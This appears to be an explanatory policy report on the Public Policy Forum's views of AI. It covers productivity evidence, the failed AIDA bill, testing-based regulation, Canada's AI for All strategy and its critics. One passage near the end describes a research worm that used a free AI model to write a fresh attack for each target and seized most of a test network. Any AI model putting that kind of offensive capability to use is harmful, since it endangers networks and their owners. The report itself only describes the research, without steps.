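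Service industries lead in AI use, as Nicholson hoped. In the Statistics Canada survey, about 42% of information and cultural businesses and 40% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 9% in construction and 4.5% in agriculture. But 40% of all businesses said AI was not relevant to them. The federal AI for All strategy aims for 60% adoption by 2034, which would require nearly every business that did not say this to use AI.

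Productivity has not risen with adoption. Quarterly figures from Statistics Canada (2026) imply that business output per hour fell by about 0.6% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but investingLive's *Canada Labor Productivity rate for Q4 -0.1% vs -0.1% estimate* (2026) reported a rise of 1.1% for 2025 as a whole. US output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. However, Wyonch writes that so far AI has measurably raised US GDP mainly through spending on data centres and equipment.

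The forecasts could still be right. TD's estimate amounts to about 0.15 points a quarter, and ordinary data revisions can be larger. In March 2026, Statistics Canada's *Labour productivity, hourly compensation and unit labour cost, fourth quarter 2025* (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 1.1%; by June the figure was 0.9%. Wyonch adds that productivity often stalls when a general purpose technology is new, because firms first spend time and money on data, training and reorganization, a pattern she calls the "productivity J-curve". Her explanation is plausible, but it means that even several more years of weak figures would not settle whether the forecasts are right.

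Studies of individual firms should be more informative. In the Statistics Canada article, Jiang Li and Huju Liu compared Canadian firms that used AI with firms that did not. The AI users were 16.8% more productive after Li and Liu adjusted for differences such as size and industry. The gap shrank to 10.2% when they accounted for how productive the firms had been before adopting AI. It shrank again, to a statistically insignificant 5.1%, when they accounted for research spending, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and staff training. Much of the apparent benefit of AI therefore came from the kind of firm that adopts it. But Li and Liu identified the adopters from surveys in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so their result is weak evidence about the tools Nicholson had in mind.

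Research on generative AI itself finds larger gains in particular tasks. Wyonch cites a review in which generative AI raised labour productivity by an average of 17% in the tasks or departments studied. She adds that firms use general tools such as ChatGPT mainly to help individual workers, not in their core operations, so the gains may not spread to the whole business. Nicholson expected faster programming to make every other industry more productive, but that can happen only if people use the resulting software.

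### Objections from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives

In July 2026 the Centre published a long critique of Canada's enthusiasm for AI, and cited Nicholson's report among those promising broad economic benefits. The Centre argues that the gains are still speculative, while some of the harms have already occurred.

The Centre's productivity evidence is weaker than it looks. The Centre presents Li and Liu's result as the record "to date", without mentioning that the surveys predate ChatGPT. It calls the 17% average a forecast, although the figure summarizes measured results. It also cites an MIT study to claim that 95% of companies' AI projects bring no measurable return. According to Wyonch, the study's 5% figure is the share of custom or enterprise systems that reach production, and 40% of organizations had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT. The Centre is right that nobody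 has shown an economy-wide gain in Canada, and it accepts that one may still come.

The Centre's objection to inevitability weakens Nicholson's case more. He writes that "opting out is not an option", because countries and companies are competing and no one has the power to stop them all. That may be true of the technology as a whole, but it does not mean that a particular hospital or employer has to use it. The Centre would slow or pause adoption until there is conclusive evidence that a system is safe and effective for a given use. This standard would be hard to meet for productivity, since much of the evidence can come only from using the system.

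The Centre also points to drawbacks that output per hour doesn't measure. Employers use AI to track workers' movements, keystrokes and eyes, which might raise measured productivity while making the job worse. Nicholson estimated that training a large model took about 2,000 megawatt hours, enough to power 180 Canadian homes for a year, and said that demand for power would not be a "show-stopper". The Centre considers the data centres that run AI every day, a single large one of which can draw more than 100 megawatts. At 100 megawatts, a data centre would take 20 hours to use as much electricity as the training run in Nicholson's estimate.

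### PPF's later work on AI and jobs

Nicholson called his report a "scene-setter" for later PPF papers that would make specific recommendations. PPF has taken up part of that agenda in *Build Big Talent*, a project meant to produce a blueprint for a national talent strategy. One of its five parts covers how schools, universities and retraining programs should prepare people for jobs that AI and other technologies will change. Another covers "brain capital", meaning brain health together with skills such as critical thinking.

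The project also published the most detailed response to Nicholson's optimism about jobs, although it does not mention him. In *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*, Manjengwa (2026) writes that AI might eliminate 10,000 or 10 million jobs within a year. The higher number is almost half of Canada's labour force, and she uses it to show how little anyone knows, not as a forecast. The opinions are her own, and she works at Mila, which receives money under the federal strategy.

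Nicholson trusts that new jobs will appear. Manjengwa wants government to plan in advance where displaced workers could go, with training that leads to recognized credentials in fields with labour shortages, such as elder care, child care and the skilled trades. She would also help food banks, settlement agencies and other non-profits adopt AI before any wave of layoffs increases demand for their services. She would require companies bidding for public AI money to explain how their projects might displace workers and what they would do about it.

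She also asks for regular public data on how AI is affecting productivity, wages and employment. Starting in 2027, Statistics Canada plans to publish new business statistics on the use, benefits and challenges of AI.

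## How does it think AI should be regulated, and where did it stand on Canada's failed AI bill?

PPF seems to have played only a small part in the debate over the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Its clearest comment on the bill came in Nicholson's 2024 report, which described AIDA as flexible and called its delay in Parliament unfortunate. Nicholson would regulate AI mainly by extending existing laws, with strict testing where mistakes could do serious harm.

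### What AIDA would have required

The government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. Most of its duties fell on companies that build, sell or run "high-impact" AI systems. These companies would have had to:

- identify and reduce the risks of harm and of biased results
- monitor whether their safeguards worked
- keep records
- publish a plain-language description of the system
- notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm

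Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, described these duties to a Commons committee in 2026 as "ex ante" measures, according to openparliament.ca. Companies would have had to act before anyone was hurt. Human rights law and negligence law, which already apply to AI, mostly take effect after someone has been harmed and complains or sues.

The industry minister would have enforced the act with the help of an AI and data commissioner, an official in the minister's own department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that broke the main duties could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system that went on to cause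 serious harm, the maximum was $25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison.

The House of Commons sent Bill C-27 to its industry committee in April 2023. The committee heard witnesses that autumn and began voting on the bill clause by clause in 2024. It was still working through the privacy sections when prorogation killed the bill in January 2025, so MPs never voted on AIDA's individual clauses.

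### Objections and amendments

Many critics objected first to how the government had written the bill. Scassa, in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, recalled that the government "took a lot of flak" for consulting so little beforehand. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* adds that labour and human rights groups thought the consultations favoured companies over the people most exposed to AI. In a letter from ISED (2023), the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the committee that he had received important feedback from stakeholders "since the tabling" of the bill. That timing lends some support to the complaint that the government consulted too little before writing it.

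The second objection was that the bill did not define a high-impact system. The government would have done that later by regulation, so MPs were considering a law without knowing which systems it covered. The government replied that regulations could keep up with the technology, and promised at least two years of further work before the act took effect. In November 2023 Champagne went further and proposed seven initial classes of high-impact system:

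- decisions about hiring and employment
- decisions about who gets a service and at what price
- biometric identification
- moderation and recommendation of online content
- health care and emergency services
- courts and tribunals
- policing

He also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

Champagne's amendments did less to make the commissioner independent. They would have set out the commissioner's powers more clearly but left the office inside ISED, whose job includes promoting the AI industry. Critics thought the same department should not also police that industry.

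AIDA also exempted federal institutions. A witness quoted in Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* pointed out that it would also not have covered tools that private companies made only for national security agencies. The union PIPSC (2023), most of whose 72,000 members work for the federal government, worried that departments were starting to use AI to evaluate employees. The government had a directive on automated decisions, but it is an internal policy that can be changed without going to Parliament.

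Industry's complaints were about cost and uncertainty. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, urged caution because Canadian businesses were already slow to adopt AI. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) was still sending the committee comments on "significant changes" to the bill 21 months after its introduction, and companies could hardly plan for rules that changed so much. But Alexandre Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company, told the committee to pass the act and extend it to the collection and labelling of data, which he said made up 80% of the work.

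Critics disagreed about whether to repair AIDA or start again. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, joined other organizations and academics in sending priority recommendations to the committee, while saying that the bill's flaws in process and substance were well documented. Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University signed "reluctantly", partly because the Assembly of First Nations had raised objections about consultation.

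### PPF's part in the debate

PPF does not appear to have sent the committee a brief on AIDA. Owen's centre at McGill, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, published a *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), but it did not speak for PPF. PPF's course with Mila covers AI law but doesn't take a side.

The remaining report, Nicholson's, was published 26 days before the bill died. He wrote that AIDA resembled the European Union's AI Act but left "more room for regulatory flexibility", and he listed the bill among signs of a supportive federal government. This was mild support. The flexibility he noted came largely from leaving important terms to be set by regulation, which was one of the critics' main complaints. He did not discuss that complaint or those about independence and government use.

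An earlier PPF paper, *Governing AI* (Munro, 2019), published in a series on technological disruption, did address some of them. Daniel Munro, a scholar at the University of Toronto, argued for managing the risks of particular uses of AI, because the same technique can be harmless in a spam filter and dangerous in predictive policing. He thought leaving AI alone would let harms spread, while restricting all of it until the risks were clear would delay its benefits.

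Munro wanted organizations to complete an "algorithm impact assessment" before using AI in health care, education, public safety or government benefits. The assessment would cover who benefits from the system and who bears the risks. A new agency of technical, legal and ethics experts would carry out assessments for federal and provincial ministries, and a separate council would monitor AI and advise government and industry. He suggested housing the council in the arm's-length Council of Canadian Academies. He also raised the idea of giving people a right to an explanation when AI makes an important decision about them, but he was unsure whether this was technically feasible.

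PPF had therefore published a plan that included expert bodies outside ISED and checks on government use of AI more than three years before AIDA, which had neither. There is little sign that PPF urged the committee to adopt the plan. Munro was not alone in proposing such assessments, and he noted in his paper that federal analysts were already working on them.

### Nicholson's approach

Nicholson notes that governments already regulate most products and services. Product liability law could cover AI in medical devices, consumer protection law could cover deceptive uses, and discrimination law could cover biased credit scoring or job screening. He would also require companies to tell people when AI is a significant part of a product, which he calls "crucially important".

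He accepts that AI needs some new methods, because nobody can follow a model's reasoning step by step and it may have learned biases from its training data. Trust therefore has to come from testing, and the testing should match the stakes. For many products he would let customers decide. For riskier ones he lists four methods:

- red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail
- independent audits
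- regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product with a limited group of users under lighter rules
- controlled trials like those for new drugs

Nicholson argues that companies have their own reasons to prove their products are safe. That works better when the customer is the person at risk. If a bank buys an AI system that wrongly rejects some loan applicants, the bank may be satisfied with it, and the applicants can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't the maker's customers. Telling them that AI was involved would help, but to win a discrimination case they would also need evidence of how the system treated other people. AIDA would have required companies to look for such bias in advance. Nicholson also doesn't say who would decide which products need strict testing, a question much like the one that troubled AIDA's critics.

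### An AI tool that reads X-rays

Nicholson gives the example of radiology, where he says an AI system should first "conclusively demonstrate" that it is at least as competent as a human. Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a tool that finds lung tumours in chest X-rays. If radiologists find 90% of the tumours in a trial and the tool finds 92%, the tool passes. The company would then have to disclose that AI was reading the scans, and it could be liable if a defect in the tool led to a missed tumour.

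But a tool that does well on average can still do badly for some patients. If three-quarters of the patients in the trial were men, the tool could reach 92% by finding 96% of men's tumours and only 80% of women's. Women would be better off with the radiologist. Nicholson knows that AI can be biased, but a regulator would have to require separate results for each group to catch this difference.

The original AIDA would have dealt with the bias more directly if the regulations had classed the tool as high-impact. The company would have had to assess and reduce the risk of biased results, keep records, publish a description of the tool and report serious harm. However, it would not have had to show that the tool was as good as a radiologist.

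Champagne's amendments would have put health care on the high-impact list but excluded uses that federal law already treats as medical devices, including diagnosis. Health Canada's device rules would have remained the main safeguard, which is close to what Nicholson recommends. Munro's impact assessment would have added a check, before a hospital used a tool, on how it affected different groups.

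### Slowing AI development

Nicholson briefly mentions existential risk as one end of a range of concerns, which he leaves aside to focus on economics. But he rules out stopping AI, because no jurisdiction "has the authority and power to call a halt".

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI systems, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed letting government block risky training but opposed a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

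Nicholson was writing about a complete halt by one country, and none of this refutes him. But his choice between accepting AI's risks and ending its development leaves out many options, including slower training and agreements between companies or governments. One company acting alone may have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

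### AI for All and its critics

After AIDA died, the government turned to a national strategy. It held a 30-day "national sprint" in October 2025 and received more than 11,000 responses, plus 32 reports from a 28-member task force, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*. This was far more consultation than AIDA had received, but its speed caused a new dispute. The open letter *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025) called the government's approach "deeply misguided".

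The task force also leaned towards business. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* page lists ten members under adoption, commercialization and investment, and four under safe AI and public trust, including Cohere's chief AI officer. Even so, some members asked for binding rules. The Logic reported that Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted firms to keep codes of practice and audit records. Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's electronic spy agency, wanted minimum security standards for large models and mandatory reports of serious incidents and near-misses.

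The government released the strategy, AI for All, in June 2026. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises new privacy and online safety laws, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and a certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. It does not promise a successor to AIDA.

CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, welcomed the spending but called the strategy "legally thin". It wanted a law like the EU's, with duties that increase with risk, and compensation for people harmed by AI. It also noted that the strategy encourages government to use AI without regulating that use, a gap that AIDA also had. Maroussia Lévesque, a Harvard researcher who had signed the recommendations on AIDA, similarly said in Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts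 Hate It* that the strategy leaves people "on the receiving end of AI systems unprotected".

Two bills followed within weeks. Bill C-36, introduced on June 15, would replace Canada's private-sector privacy law. It includes rights concerning automated decisions and fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Law professor Michael Geist estimated that it would not take effect until about 2030. The other bill would require social media platforms to ban children under 16, according to Karadeglija's *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). It also covers AI chatbots, according to the description of a podcast episode, *Canada's AI minister to Big Tech*.

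Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026) reported that the government plans a single regulator for privacy and online safety. These bills would cover some of the same uses of AI as AIDA, but through privacy and platform law. A company whose system made a dangerous mistake without misusing personal data might fall outside both.

### Nicholson's three themes

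Nicholson ended his report with three themes for a Canadian AI strategy, and AI for All has something on each of them.

| Nicholson, 2024 | AI for All, 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonize rules between countries and provinces, with priority for data and privacy | Shared standards with allies; a new privacy law | No plan to harmonize provincial AI rules |
| Support a few high-payoff areas, such as electricity, health care and supply chains | Five priority sectors, with the first $200 million "mission" in health | The sectors are broad, and include agriculture and manufacturing |
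| Make government a model user and early customer | Faster federal purchasing of AI; government as "anchor customer" for Canadian firms | Less on using government's experience to write better rules |

The missing provincial rules matter most for Nicholson's plan because he relies on existing law, much of which is provincial, including the laws on health care delivery and doctor licensing. A company selling the X-ray tool across Canada could still face different requirements in each province.

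These similarities are weak evidence that PPF influenced the strategy. Other groups had proposed the same things, and CIPPIC found that AI for All matched many of its own recommendations, including using public purchasing to support Canadian AI. The strategy does not mention PPF or Nicholson. ISED listed no task force member under PPF's name, and Owen served on it as director of his McGill centre. PPF may have been among the thousands of other respondents. PPF did have access to the minister responsible, Evan Solomon, who appeared on its podcast in *Evan Solomon on the promise and perils of AI* (2026), but that episode came out a week after the strategy.

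### A PPF fellow's case for European rules

The next day PPF published an article by Manjengwa, who gives safety much more weight than Nicholson did. She calculates that the $50 million for the AI Safety Institute is about 2% of the strategy's $2.3 billion package, and compares it with the £100 million Britain used to launch its own. She argues that companies have reasons to pay for data centres and start-ups, but that safety is a public good that perhaps only government will fund. Her most concrete example is an experimental computer worm built by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. It used a free AI model to write a new attack for each target, and took over nearly three-quarters of a test network in a week.

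Manjengwa and Nicholson agree that Canada is too small to set the world's rules. He concludes that it should work through international forums and standards bodies. She thinks it should build on the EU's AI Act and adapt it to local conditions, because a purely Canadian standard would burden Canadian companies without binding anyone else. She writes that the EU's code of practice "mandates" evidence-based audits, but signing the code is voluntary.

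Her argument is strongest for Canadian firms that sell AI in Europe, since they have to follow the EU's rules anyway. For a firm that sells only in Canada, European rules would be a new cost, and Parliament would again have to decide whether the protection was worth it.
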